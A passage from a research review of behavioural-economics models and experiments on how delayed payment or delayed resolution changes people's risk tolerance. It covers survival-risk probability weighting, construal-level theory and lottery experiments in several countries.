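The survey therefore links doubt to impatience. It doesn't show that doubt makes people accept more risk when outcomes are delayed, since the lotteries involved no delay. Even people who reported no worries had an estimated survival probability well below 1, so either they had doubts they did not report or the estimate also measures something else. Epper and Fehr-Duda say the ultimate test would be to change people's beliefs about survival directly.

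A special taste for certainty can produce some of the same behaviour without full subproportionality. Saito's *Strotz Meets Allais* made this correction to Halevy's result about impatience. Extra impatience toward the present requires only the certainty effect, the version of the common-ratio pattern in which one option is sure, but impatience that keeps declining as the delay grows requires the full pattern. Epper and Fehr-Duda note that, similarly, a rise in risk tolerance between today and some future date needs only the certainty effect, while a continuing rise from one future date to the next needs subproportionality. An experiment that compares today with a single later date therefore cannot distinguish the certainty effect from full subproportionality.

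### Early news and news in instalments

If the lottery resolves today but pays later, only the survival risk remains after today. In Epper and Fehr-Duda's model, the decision maker values such a lottery one stage at a time, starting from the last, so she weights the survival risk separately from the lottery. The high prize gets its ordinary weight w(p), and she is exactly as cautious as she would be if the lottery also paid today.

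In this model, option B on the 50% row of Noussair and Wu's choices is worth a sure $8.66 on the payment date if a person learns the outcome early and $13.08 if she learns it late. She should therefore prefer to learn it late, even if nothing else about the payment changes. The experiments in *Temporal Risk Resolution* found the opposite, with later news making people more pessimistic. The model may be right about some people, but it cannot describe everyone.

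News can also arrive in instalments, as it did for the women exposed to DES. Suppose the low prize has a 1% total chance and the person could learn at any of twelve evenly spaced moments that she will get it. If she values the lottery stage by stage, the low prize's weight is 0.026, compared with 0.0075 when all the news comes at the end. With about 180 instalments, the weight is 0.095, the same as with no delay.

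The instalments make her more cautious because at each one she faces a near-certain good outcome and a tiny chance of a bad one, and gives the tiny chance too much weight. This could matter for any risk that people monitor closely, but Epper and Fehr-Duda knew of no experiment that had tested it with real delays.

### Extending the model to losses

Epper and Fehr-Duda work out their model only for gains. The calculation in this subsection is this report's extension of the model to losses. It applies the same curve to the worst outcome instead of the best one and assumes that the loss never happens if something intervenes first, such as a flawed product going out of use.

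With these assumptions, a 1% chance of an immediate loss has a weight of 0.117. If the loss is delayed by the same two periods, the chance that it arrives falls to 0.64%, which has a weight of 0.106. How much this worries her also depends on what she compares the loss with. A cost she pays today keeps its full weight, so the relevant number for that comparison is 0.106. A sure loss on the same later date might never arrive either, so it has a weight of only 0.513. Relative to it, the 1% loss has a weight of 0.106 / 0.513, or 0.206.

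The table uses these weights to show the most someone would pay to remove a 1% chance of ending up $1,000 worse off, if she values every dollar equally and has no other reason to discount the future.

| How she sees the risk | Risk and payment today | Risk and payment both in two periods | Risk in two periods, payment today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promised $1,000 that may not come | $95 | $7 | $4 |
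| A loss of $1,000 | $117 | $206 | $106 |
| Expected value only | $10 | $10 | $6 |

Delay therefore makes her much less careful if she sees the risk as a small chance of missing a prize, but more careful if she sees it as a small chance of a loss and compares it with a sure loss on the same date. She becomes slightly less careful if she has to pay today to prevent a later loss. She still underreacts, because the chance of the loss has fallen by 36% but the amount she would pay has fallen by only 10%.

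Releasing a product that may cause a loss later is closest to the last column. A manager might still describe the release as a 99% chance of a good result, and this description alone would move him from the second row to the first.

Applying these numbers directly to catastrophes would be a mistake. Researchers usually fit such curves to chances between about 5% and 95%, so the 1% figures are already an extrapolation. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the curve gives a weight of 4.8%, which would make almost any benefit too small to justify a catastrophic risk. The assumption that the loss can disappear is also wrong for some harms. If the company goes bankrupt before its product injures anyone, its shareholders may avoid paying compensation, but the product can still injure customers.

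### Why the chooser loses her nerve

In the earlier example, a person's option B resolves and pays in two periods, with a 50% chance of the higher prize. Suppose she can instead choose a sure $10 paid on the same date. B is worth $13.08 to her now, so she chooses B. One period later, if nothing has gone wrong, B is worth $12.05 to her. On the day B resolves, it is worth $8.66, and she wishes she had chosen the $10.

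The odds and prizes have not changed, and she has learned nothing about how the lottery will turn out. But the danger of not getting paid has passed, so the $10 is now truly certain, and certainty has a special appeal for her. Most of the change comes in the last period. The weight on a 1% chance of the worse prize rises in the same way, from 0.0075 at two periods to 0.010 at one period and 0.095 on the day.

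Someone who doesn't foresee this will make bold plans and then try to abandon them. Someone who does could commit herself in advance, for example by accepting a penalty for changing her mind. She could also value the lottery stage by stage from the start, which keeps her plans consistent but makes her more cautious.

The direction of the change again depends on how the outcome is described. When the model is extended to losses, a person choosing between a possible loss and a sure loss on the same date becomes more willing to take the risk as the date approaches, because the weight of the possible loss falls from 0.206 to 0.117.

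Epper and Fehr-Duda use their model to explain why some air passengers paid exorbitant prices to insure their lives for a single flight, although few people buy ordinary life insurance. The risk of a flight is resolved within hours, while death from other causes seems far away. The purchases fit the model, but a vivid fear of crashing would also explain them.

### Do people merge risks on different dates?

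Epper and Fehr-Duda have also argued that people combine payments on different dates into possible streams of money and then weight the probabilities of those streams. Economists call this time-first evaluation. In the alternative, risk-first evaluation, people weight the risks on each date separately and add up the results. Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger tested the two in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams* (2017).

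A person is choosing between a sure $10 in a week and a 50% chance of $20 in a week. Both options then gain the same separate 90% chance of $19 in four weeks. This gives her no reason to change her mind if she weights the probabilities at each date separately, but it does if she weights the probabilities of whole payment streams. The sure option now gives her a 90% chance of both payments and the risky one a 45% chance, and under typical weighting curves this makes the risky option more attractive. If the added payment has only a 10% chance, the same curves make the safe option more attractive.

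The experiment used this design with 144 undergraduates, and Andreoni and colleagues analysed data from 105 of them. Each student went down a list of choices between a sure $10 and a rising chance of $20, and the researchers recorded the chance at which the student switched from the sure $10. The average switching point was 68.9% without an extra payment and between 68.1% and 69.9% with each of the four extra payments.

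Individual students switched at a different row in 57% of comparisons, but moves toward more caution (28.5%) and less caution (28.3%) were about equally common. In a second series, where time-first weighting implied almost no changes, students still switched at a different row in 47% of comparisons. These changes look much more like noise than like time-first weighting.

This is a problem for the broader theory, but it weakens the survival-risk explanation less than it may seem to. The extra payment came on a different date and depended on a separate draw, whereas survival risk affects the same payment, on the same date, as the lottery. A person could weight each date separately and still combine the chance of winning with the chance of getting paid. Andreoni and colleagues also acknowledge that an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger clearly rejects risk-first evaluation, so neither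 method fits all the evidence.

### Models without survival risk

A person might dislike near risks more than distant ones. Eisenbach and Schmalz (2016), in *Anxiety in the face of risk*, model this by letting risk aversion fall as the risk gets further away. In a simple version, she has square-root utility for a risk she faces today and values every dollar equally for a later one. At a 50% chance, option B is then worth $6.49 to her if the risk is today and $9.88 if it is later, so she chooses the safer option A for today and B for a later date. She too switches from B to A as the date approaches, and Eisenbach and Schmalz suggest that investors may accept withdrawal fees partly to protect themselves against such changes of mind.

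In this model, unlike the survival model, delay changes utility and leaves the probability weights alone. Epper and Fehr-Duda point out that a change in utility cannot explain a stronger effect for small chances of the best prize. Abdellaoui and colleagues found that delay changed optimism and hardly affected utility, which also counts against this model.

The approach is still useful in finance. *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty*, by Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz, uses it to explain why investors seem to demand less compensation for risks further in the future. Their model does not need the implausibly strong preference for early news that the usual recursive models require.

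Other economists use "anxiety" differently, to mean the unpleasantness of living with an unresolved risk. In Wu's 1999 model, an unresolved gamble affects how a person feels while she waits, which changes her decision weights. Caplin and Leahy (2001) present a more general model in which utility includes feelings about the future. Suppose a risk-neutral person values option B at $9.88 and option A at $9.00, but three months of worrying about B would be as bad as losing $1.50. She chooses B if its outcome is revealed today, but A if B's outcome is revealed in three months, even if the payment date is the same.

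Eisenbach and Schmalz's anxious investor therefore becomes calmer when a risk is further away, while the worrier becomes more reluctant to take the risk because she has longer to wait. The worrier's behaviour fits the pessimism people showed in *Temporal Risk Resolution*. But people can also enjoy waiting, as many lottery ticket buyers do, so these models do not always imply caution.

Baucells and Heukamp (2012) treat delay as a loss of probability. In their model, a chance p of a prize in t years has the weight w(p × exp(−r × t)), where r is the rate at which delay reduces probability and is smaller for larger prizes. Epper and Fehr-Duda object that delay lowers the weight on a prize, so the model can produce more risk tolerance only because r is smaller for larger prizes. This is true if the prize's weight is considered alone. But if the alternative is a smaller sure sum on the same date,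 delay lowers the weight on that sum too, and the common-ratio pattern is then enough to favour the gamble even if r is the same for both. A more serious limitation is that the model covers only gambles with one prize that resolve and pay at the same time, so it cannot separate the resolution date from the consequence date.

Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, keep the idea that a promised reward may never arrive but replace probability weighting with imagined surprises. A person pictures the possible events one by one, and a bad surprise counts for more than an equally large good one. The way she pictures the outcome being settled determines whether she discounts a reward with a stated risk less or more than a sure one. Discounting the risky reward less means becoming more risk tolerant as delay grows, so the model allows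 risk tolerance to rise or fall. The analysis covers only gains.

### Construal-level theory and its failed replication

Psychologists have offered another explanation, construal-level theory, according to which people think about near events in concrete detail and distant ones in abstract terms. For example, people think about love and celebration a year before a friend's wedding, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before.

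Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) applied this to gambling by treating the size of a prize as the purpose of a gamble and the odds as a detail of how to achieve it. People should care more about the prize when a gamble is far off and more about the odds when it is close, and their studies supported this. It would explain why people accept long shots more readily when the gamble is far off. For a rare catastrophe, though, the same effect could make people more cautious, because they would think about the size of the disaster and neglect how unlikely it is.

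The first step of the explanation, that distance makes people think more abstractly, is now in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) tested it with 11,775 participants from 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of an everyday action, one giving its purpose and the other how to do it. For example, making a list could be described as getting organised or as writing things down.

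In a direct replication of a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, which had 2,941 participants, distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and the unlikelihood of an event had an effect of 0.03. Social distance seemed to have an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared when Calderon and colleagues accounted for how positive the descriptions sounded.

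Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argued that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. They also called some of the manipulations weak or confusing. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalyzed part of the data and when they ran a new replication.

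These criticisms could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. If the original estimate was right and inattentive people showed no effect, more than nine in ten participants would have had to be inattentive to bring the effect down to 0.08. Maier and coauthors also found an effect close to zero when they reanalyzed the older literature and corrected for publication bias. Time may have a small effect on abstraction, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near as large as the original study suggested.

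Calderon and colleagues did not test gambling, so people may still give less attention to the odds of distant gambles. But if distance hardly changes how abstractly people think, abstract thinking is a poor explanation for any such effect.

### What the models predict

The table compares each model with a choice in which everything happens today. It covers lotteries over gains and assumes that nobody can use early news to plan. The last column is about a person who reconsiders a late-resolving lottery shortly before it resolves.

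| Model | Early news, late consequence | Late news, late consequence | As the date approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | Same risk tolerance | Same risk tolerance | No change |
| Recursive utility | Higher or lower, depending on her preferences | Higher or lower, depending on her preferences | She keeps to her plan |
| Survival risk with subproportional weights | Same | Higher, especially for small chances of a large prize | More cautious, unless she values the risk stage by stage |
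| Risk aversion that declines with the horizon | Same if an early resolution makes the risk a near one, otherwise higher | Higher | More cautious |
| Worry while waiting | Same | Lower, or higher if she enjoys the wait | Can change in either direction |
| Baucells and Heukamp | No prediction | Higher, compared with a sure sum on the same date | More cautious |
| Anticipated surprise | Depends on how she pictures the outcome | Depends on how she pictures the outcome | Depends on how she pictures the outcome |
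| Construal-level theory | No clear prediction | Higher for large prizes with poor odds | More attention to the odds |

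## Experiments in which the consequences come later

Most experiments on delayed consequences test the hypothesis, from Jones and Johnson's *Delay of Consequences and the Riskiness of Decisions* (1973), that the longer people have to wait for the consequences of a decision, the more they tend to choose risky options.

Nisan and Minkowich reported the opposite in the same year. Their participants preferred a small chance of a large payoff when they expected the result immediately, but a large chance of a small payoff when they expected it in a week. Savadori and Mittone write in *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets* that Nisan and Minkowich thought waiting made the payoffs less vivid but not the odds, which were abstract anyway. Construal-level theory assumes roughly the reverse.

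Jones and Johnson thought the implications of a study by Nisan applied only to tasks of skill. In such tasks, someone who can practise during the delay may have better odds later, so she could take more risk without having become more risk tolerant.

The results of most later studies match those of Jones and Johnson. However, in nearly all of these studies the resolution date and the consequence date moved together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

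### Ten choices, now or in three months

In Noussair and Wu's main treatment, 44 students twice filled in the sheet of ten choices between option A ($10 or $8) and option B ($19.25 or $0.50). The first sheet was for lotteries that paid at the end of the session, and the second was for the same lotteries paying three months later. Each student rolled a ten-sided die twice for each sheet, once to pick the choice that counted and once to settle the lottery. For the second sheet, they had to come back to the laboratory to roll the die and collect their money. Noussair and Wu chose a date in the same academic year so that students would expect to be there.

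Seventeen students made fewer safe choices for the later lottery, four made more, and 23 made the same number. If the students who changed were as likely to make fewer safe choices as to make more, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

The average number of safe choices fell only slightly, from 5.43 to 5.20. Each row adds ten percentage points to the chance of the higher prize, so the average student was willing to choose the risky option when that chance was about two points lower. Thirteen of the 17 moved by a single row. One student went the other way, from three safe choices to nine, and without this student the average would have fallen by 0.37 instead of 0.23.

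A small doubt about future payment can shift choices by one row. For a person who values every dollar equally and weights probabilities by Prelec's curve, a 1% chance of not getting paid is enough to reduce the number of safe choices from five to four.

Noussair and Wu estimate that 38.6% of people are more risk tolerant toward the later lottery, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 53%. They call the lower end conservative because a sheet with such large steps misses small changes. But students can also change rows carelessly. If careless changes go in both directions equally often, and the four students who became more cautious were all careless, then about four of the 17 who became more risk tolerant were careless too, and the true share is nearer 30%.

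Participants also always filled in the sheet for the later lottery second, so the order could have affected the result. Noussair and Wu argue that the order would have weakened their result, because Harrison and coauthors had found that people tend to be more cautious on such a sheet when they have already made another decision.

Nineteen other students took part in two further treatments. One used a front-end delay, meaning that even the earliest outcome lay in the future. Students chose between lotteries that resolved and paid the next day, and then between lotteries that did so two months and a day later. This tested whether people treat only immediate gambles differently or become steadily more risk tolerant as a gamble moves further away. Five students were more risk tolerant toward the more distant lottery, none was less, and 14 made the same number of safe choices in both. A result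 this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

In the other treatment, ten students compared today's lottery with one that paid twice as much in two months. Noussair and Wu doubled the later prizes because they worried that people might discount a distant $19.25 to a much smaller sum, and then take more risk because less seemed to be at stake, though this cannot happen under discounted expected utility. Someone would need an annual discount rate of 6,300% to discount the doubled prizes back to their original size. Three of the ten students were more risk tolerant toward the later lottery, one was less, and six did not change.

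That result is too weak to rule out the explanation, and the same ten students also give some evidence against the main finding. They filled in one sheet for today and another, with the original prizes, for two months and a day later. Two students were more risk tolerant on the sheet for the later date, two were less, and six were the same. Ten people are too few to overturn a result from 44, but they show how easily the effect can disappear in a small group.

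### Long shots gain more from delay

The effect can be much larger when one option is a small chance of a large prize. Savadori and Mittone asked students in Trento to choose between a 60% chance of €14 and a 2% chance of €400, which have similar expected values (€8.40 and €8.00). Each student made one choice for one date, so none could tell that the experiment was about delay. The students played for real money, and both the draw and the payment came on the later date.

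In the first experiment, 9 of 42 students chose the long shot when they would play the same day, and 18 of 42 chose it when they would play in a month. The second experiment compared four dates, with 50 students for each.

| When the lottery is played and paid | Share choosing the 2% chance of €400 | p-value of the difference from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 24% | |
| Two weeks later | 30% | 0.50 |
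| Three months later | 46% | 0.02 |
| Six months later | 56% | 0.001 |

Savadori and Mittone had expected the effect to fade at six months, because such a distant game might be too abstract to imagine, but it kept growing. The difference between the two-week group (30%) and the six-month group (56%) is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.009). Neither group could play immediately, so this difference supports the suggestion from the small front-end-delay treatment that risk tolerance keeps rising from one future date to the next.

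The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With 50 people in each group, the same-day and six-month groups differed by 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 50 points.

It probably also overstates what would happen with other lotteries. Savadori and Mittone first ran pilot experiments with several pairs of lotteries, then used in all four of their experiments a pair very similar to the one that had shown the strongest effect of delay. Choosing lotteries this way is reasonable for studying why an effect occurs, but not for estimating its typical size.

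Their fourth experiment had 629 participants but no real money. When the lotteries were described in words and numbers, the odds of choosing the safer option were 2.48 times as high for people who imagined playing now as for people who imagined playing in six months. The corresponding ratio in the real-money experiment was about 4.

This experiment also tested the construal-level explanation, that distance makes people think more about the prize. If that were right, a picture of the prize money should have strengthened the effect of delay. Instead, the ratio fell to 2.07. A pie chart of the odds lowered it to 1.88, which fits the idea that people pay less attention to the odds when a gamble is far off. Neither change was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

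Savadori and Mittone's third experiment asked 107 people how they felt about the two lotteries before choosing. Those who imagined playing in three months felt less positive about the 60% chance of €14 than those who imagined playing now, but no different about the long shot at €400. Savadori and Mittone conclude that delay makes the safer option less appealing rather than making the big prize more tempting. This is plausible, but the experiment's other results weaken the support for it. People also rated the €400 prize itself less positively when it was further away, which Savadori and Mittone could not explain. Participants' choices did not differ significantly between the two dates, and the paper is inconsistent about which way the small difference went.

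### Probability weights or utility

Abdellaoui and colleagues wanted to know whether delay changes how people value money or how they weight probabilities. They compared two-outcome lotteries that had the same delay and asked for certainty equivalents payable on the same date as the lottery, so that impatience would not affect the answers.

Researchers can measure how quickly extra money loses value for a person by changing the prizes while keeping the odds fixed. They can then vary the odds with the prizes fixed to measure how much weight the person gives each probability. Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated both and attributed the whole rise in risk tolerance to the probability weights.

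They suggested that emotions might be the reason, because a person may expect less joy or disappointment from a lottery that is months away. Rottenstreich and Hsee had found that people react more sharply to probabilities near zero and one when the prize is emotional, such as meeting and kissing a favourite film star, than when it is $50 in cash. Weaker emotions could therefore bring the probability weights closer to the stated odds. This would explain why a nearly certain prize receives more weight after a delay, but not why people become more optimistic across the whole range, since it would lower the weight on a very small chance of winning.

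Idzikowska, Tyszka and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Delay on Risk Tolerance and Probability Weights*, tested a wider range of probabilities. In their first experiment, they analysed the answers of 52 students in Warsaw who valued lotteries that paid either 3,000 zloty (then about $800) or nothing. Each lottery and the sure sum it was compared with paid out at the same time, either immediately or after three or twelve months. The table gives the median certainty equivalents in zloty.

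| Chance of winning 3,000 zloty | Expected value | Now | In 3 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 117 | 170 | 246 |
| 25% | 750 | 451 | 474 | 380 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 750 | 1,060 | 1,201 |
| 75% | 2,250 | 1,406 | 1,494 | 1,570 |
| 95% | 2,850 | 2,080 | 2,261 | 2,385 |

The medians mostly rise with delay, although in the 25% row the median is lower at twelve months than today. Only the differences in the 5% row are statistically significant, and those in the 50% row fall just short of significance. At a 5% chance, the typical student valued a lottery today at less than its expected value and a lottery in a year at well above it. This agrees with Savadori and Mittone's finding that low-probability lotteries gain the most from delay.

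These numbers are very noisy. Idzikowska and colleagues asked a second group of students the same questions about immediate lotteries, and that group's median for the 5% chance was 175 zloty instead of 117. This difference between two groups who answered identical questions was about as large as the effect of a three-month delay. The students also had little reason to think hard about their answers, because the experimenters paid only one randomly chosen participant.

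Idzikowska and colleagues' conclusion that delay changed both utility and probability weighting seems to contradict Abdellaoui and colleagues, but the data behind it cannot show which of the two changed. Every lottery in the experiment had the same prize. Under the equations Idzikowska and colleagues used, a person whose utility had become less curved would therefore give the same answers as a person who had become more optimistic at every probability. Abdellaoui and colleagues' result remains the better evidence.

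Kemel and Paraschiv's experiment best isolates the effect of the consequence date, because it controlled for both discounting and the timing of resolution. People were still more risk tolerant when the consequences came later, mainly because of optimism. So at least part of the effect in the other studies seems to come from the late consequence itself rather than from learning the outcome late. This result is also a problem for the basic survival-risk model, which predicts no extra risk tolerance if the lottery resolves immediately and only the payment is delayed.

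A second experiment of this kind would be useful. A bibliographic database lists three works from 2024 and 2025 that cite Kemel and Paraschiv, and none of their titles suggests a replication.

### When the safe option pays today

The studies described so far set the same date for the safer and the riskier option, but in many real decisions the dates differ. For example, a plaintiff may have to choose between a settlement today and a court case that could bring more money in a year. In their second experiment, Idzikowska and colleagues offered the sure sum immediately and delayed only the lottery. They analysed data from 48 students.

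The median student valued a 5% chance of 3,000 zloty at 175 zloty when the lottery was immediate, but at only 99 zloty when it was three or twelve months away. With a 25% chance, the value fell from 369 zloty for an immediate lottery to 205 for one a year away. Preferring money sooner explains only part of these falls of more than 40%, because the students' choices between sure payments implied a discount of only about 13% for a year.

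At high probabilities, delay made little difference. The median for a 95% chance was 2,250 zloty now and 2,361 in a year, although impatience should have lowered the later figure. Idzikowska and colleagues still conclude that, overall, people are less risk tolerant when they compare a delayed lottery with money today. They suggest that people dislike accepting a wait and a risk together, or find a long period of uncertainty unpleasant.

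In a working paper described by Idzikowska and colleagues, Rolison and coauthors found the same reversal when the sure sum was immediate, but not the usual increase in risk tolerance when both options were delayed. This null result deserves more attention than it has had, because the increase is the main finding of this literature.

*Willingness to Pay to Reduce Future Risk* describes an experiment in which participants received cash and a risky lottery, and said how much they would pay to exchange the lottery for a safer one. They would play the lottery immediately, in eight weeks or in 25 weeks. In two other treatments, the experimenters replaced the wait with a chance that the participant would never get to play. The experimenters found present bias, which means giving the present special weight compared with any later date, in both the delayed treatments and the ones that replaced the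 delay. This fits the idea that people treat delay partly as a risk of never getting paid.

In these results, the effect of delay on risk tolerance depends on whether both options are delayed or only the risky one. People often choose the riskier option more readily when both are delayed. Impatience and a dislike of waiting can make the risky option less attractive when it alone is delayed, especially if the chance of winning is small.

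### Investing money that has not arrived yet

People sometimes group the experiment in Nikolov's (2020) *Do Time Delay and Investment Decisions* with these studies, although it moved none of the three dates. Nikolov asked 350 adults in Morogoro, Tanzania, to divide 2,000 shillings, about $1.30, between a safe and a risky investment. The safe investment returned the amount invested, and the risky one returned five times the amount if they won a coin toss and nothing if they lost.

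All participants made a binding plan on the first day, then learned the result and collected the money four weeks later. The five groups differed in when they received the cash and put it into a "savings" cup and a "business" cup according to their plan. One group did this on the first day, and the others did it one, two, three or four weeks later. The research team then took the cash back and kept it until the payout.

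People who received the cash after four weeks planned to invest about 226 shillings more in the risky option than people who received it on the first day, a difference of 11% of the 2,000 shillings. Without statistical adjustments for differences between the participants, the difference is 268 shillings, or 13%. The day on which people receive the cash should not matter to a consistent decision maker, because it affects neither the odds nor the payments.

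Nikolov summarises the effect as about 57 shillings for each week of delay, but the first week alone accounts for 110 of the 226 shillings. Much of the effect may therefore depend on whether people receive the money today or later, rather than on how long they wait, although the one-week estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

Nikolov's explanation is that people judge an investment by how much they could lose relative to what they feel they already have. Money due in a month feels less like theirs than money they have or are about to get, so losing it hurts less and they risk it more easily. In his model, people discount the sum they expect to receive, which lowers the point from which they count losses. He acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule out other explanations. For example, the instructions emphasised the dates, which may have influenced people.

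The experiment is valuable because it involved ordinary adults outside a university, most of them working in informal agriculture. It also suggests a complication for the other studies, since delaying a payment may change whether people think of the money as their own, which could raise risk tolerance without changing how they see the odds.

### Unknown odds and trust in other people

Participants in all these experiments were told the odds, but people making real decisions often don't know them. Economists call this ambiguity, and most people dislike it. Özgümüs, Rau and Trautmann studied both known and unknown odds in *Delayed risk in individual and social decisions* (2024), asking people how much they would pay for lotteries that resolved immediately or in two weeks.

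People offered less for long shots than for safer lotteries. Construal-level theory predicts that this gap shrinks when the lotteries are further in the future. Delay narrowed the gap when people did not know the odds, but not when they did. People also disliked ambiguity less when the long shots were further in the future.

This is consistent with Savadori and Mittone, who also found no significant effect after two weeks with known odds. Two weeks may be too short, or delay may influence people more easily when they aren't told the probability. Only an experiment that combines unknown odds with longer delays could distinguish between these explanations.

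Özgümüs and his coauthors also used a trust game, in which one person decides how much money to entrust to another, who then decides how much to give back. People entrusted less money when the other person would decide in the future, and they were right to, because those who decided in the future gave back less. In this game, delay made people more cautious because it made the risk worse. A manager who relies on a supplier or partner to behave well next year faces this kind of risk, and should not treat it like a lottery with fixed odds.

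### How large and how general the effect is

For gains, the evidence supports a modest increase in risk tolerance when both options are delayed by a month or more. Several research groups have found this increase, using different methods in different countries. It appears both when the same people choose for two dates and when different people choose for each date. The exceptions are Rolison and coauthors, who found no increase, and Nisan and Minkowich, who found a decrease with a delay of one week. Delays of two weeks have had little effect when people knew the odds.

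The size of the effect varies between experiments. In Noussair and Wu's experiment, most students' choices did not change over three months, and the average change was worth about two percentage points of probability. In Savadori and Mittone's, the share choosing the long shot nearly doubled over the same period. This difference probably has more to do with the lotteries than with the students. Noussair and Wu's sheet could not detect small changes, whereas Savadori and Mittone picked a pair of lotteries that was likely to show an effect. Neither study's figure is therefore a reliable basis for predicting how delay will affect a particular decision.

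The experiments also cover short periods. The longest delay in Idzikowska and colleagues' work was twelve months, and the other delays described here were six months or less. Noussair and Wu speculate that people might become risk neutral or even seek risk if the delay were long enough. Savadori and Mittone's data show no sign of levelling off at six months, but that is a weak basis for predicting what happens over ten years.

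A bigger gap is the lack of evidence on very small probabilities. The smallest chance in these experiments was 2%, and it was a chance of something good. The nearest comparison to a rare catastrophe is the 95% lottery in Warsaw, which had a 5% chance of paying nothing. The median student would have given up 920 of the 3,000 zloty to avoid that chance today, but only 615 zloty if everything happened in a year. The expected loss from that chance was 150 zloty in both cases. So the students appeared to worry less about an unlikely bad outcome when it was further away, while still giving it far more weight than its probability warranted. The difference between the two amounts was not statistically significant, and extrapolating from 5% to 1 in 10,000 would go far beyond the range that anyone tested.

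There is even less evidence about losses. Participants in the experiments by Noussair and Wu, Savadori and Mittone, Idzikowska and colleagues, and Nikolov could fail to win, but could not end up with less money than they had brought. Noussair and Wu cite a 1994 study by Shelley, who found that people discounted lotteries more heavily when all the outcomes were losses than when they were gains. That suggests people may take a possible future loss too lightly when they compare it with a benefit today. It doesn't show whether they prefer a risky future loss to a sure loss on the same date, which is the comparison that matches the experiments on gains. Extending the survival-risk model to losses implies that delay would make people more careful in that comparison, so how delay affects choices about gains is not a reliable guide to how it affects choices about losses.

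## Experiments in which only the resolution of the risk comes later

Suppose two lotteries have the same prizes and odds, and both pay in three months. An experimenter draws one today and the other on the day of payment. A person would discount both prizes by the same amount, expect to be equally rich when either one pays, and face the same chance that the money never arrives. If she is consistent, she has no reason to treat the two lotteries differently, unless she can use the early news to plan her spending. In experiments that also delayed the payment, any of these three factors could have contributed to the result.

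If she still treats them differently, the reason probably has to do with the wait for the news. She might dread or enjoy the wait, or weigh the odds differently when the draw is still to come. She might also combine her doubts about getting paid with the odds of the lottery, but only when both resolve together, as Epper and Fehr-Duda assume.

### Matching an early chance with a late one

*Temporal Risk* (Abdellaoui, Diecidue and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments of this kind. *Temporal Risk Resolution* is an earlier title of the same work, not separate evidence. People chose between lotteries with two possible prizes. All the lotteries paid on one fixed future date but resolved either immediately or later.

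The measure was the matching probability, the chance that makes a person indifferent between two options. Suppose a lottery that resolves today offers a 50% chance of the higher prize. If a person finds the same lottery resolved later equally attractive only when it offers 55%, she needs five extra percentage points to accept learning the result later. If 45% is enough, she prefers to learn it later. Because the measure is a probability, researchers can use it without first estimating how much she values money.

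In Kreps and Porteus's model, these answers can also be used to find the function f, which converts the value of an outcome in the later period into its value today. Suppose the higher prize has a utility of 1 and the lower prize a utility of 0, and f is scaled so that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. An early lottery with a chance p of the higher prize is then worth p, and a late one with a chance q is worth f(q). The person is indifferent when f(q) = p, so each answer gives one point on the graph of f. If f(v) is v squared, for example, a 50% chance with early news matches a 71% chance with late news.

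The resolution date might instead change how people weight the probabilities. If only the probability weights depend on the date, the matching probability does not depend on the prizes, whereas in Kreps and Porteus's model it generally does.

Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted a general model that allows for both explanations and found that probability weighting described and predicted the choices better. When the lottery resolved later, people became less sensitive to the chance of winning and more pessimistic about it.

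To illustrate this combination with invented numbers, suppose a person gives a chance p of the higher prize a weight of 0.10 + 0.80p when the lottery resolves today and 0.11 + 0.74p when it resolves later. Epper and Fehr-Duda note that straight lines like these approximate the usual curves very well, except at extreme probabilities.

| Chance of the higher prize | Weight with early news | Weight with late news | Late chance that matches the early one |
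|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.184 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.480 | 52.7% |
| 90% | 0.820 | 0.776 | 95.9% |

When the better prize has a 10% chance, she hardly cares when the news comes, because her insensitivity raises the prize's weight by about as much as her pessimism lowers it. At a 90% chance, both lower the weight, and she needs a chance of nearly 96% to accept late news. The worse prize's 10% chance then gets a weight of 0.18 with early news and 0.224 with late news. So if people's real weights change this way, late news makes them worry more about an unlikely disappointment.

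### The prediction of more risk tolerance

Epper and Fehr-Duda predict the opposite, and their model implies a large effect even when people have little doubt about getting paid. With Prelec's curve and a 1% chance that the money never arrives, a 42% chance resolved late would match a 50% chance resolved early. In *Temporal Risk*, people's pessimism raised the matching probability instead of lowering it.

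They present it as established that people tolerate more risk when it is resolved later, and their appendix lists seven studies from 1994 to 2017 as evidence. Four of these give weaker support than the list suggests. *Investment, Resolution of Risk, and the Role of Affect* criticises three of them, by Chew and Ho, Ahlbrecht and Weber, and Lovallo and Kahneman, among studies that either used hypothetical scenarios or varied something besides the resolution date. The fourth, by Ganguly and Tasoff, is about people's demand for information rather than how much risk they accept.

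In the main text of their paper, Epper and Fehr-Duda make the more modest claim that a substantial share of people favour late resolution when money is at stake, citing a 2011 article by von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström. An earlier version of that article, *Risk Preferences in the Small for a Large Population* (2008), describes the experiment. The researchers analysed choices by 1,422 members of a Dutch household panel chosen to represent the population, a much broader group than in most experiments. Winnings were paid three months later, and the lotteries resolved either straight after the experiment or just before the payment. A whole screen of the instructions explained that only the date when participants learned the outcome would vary.

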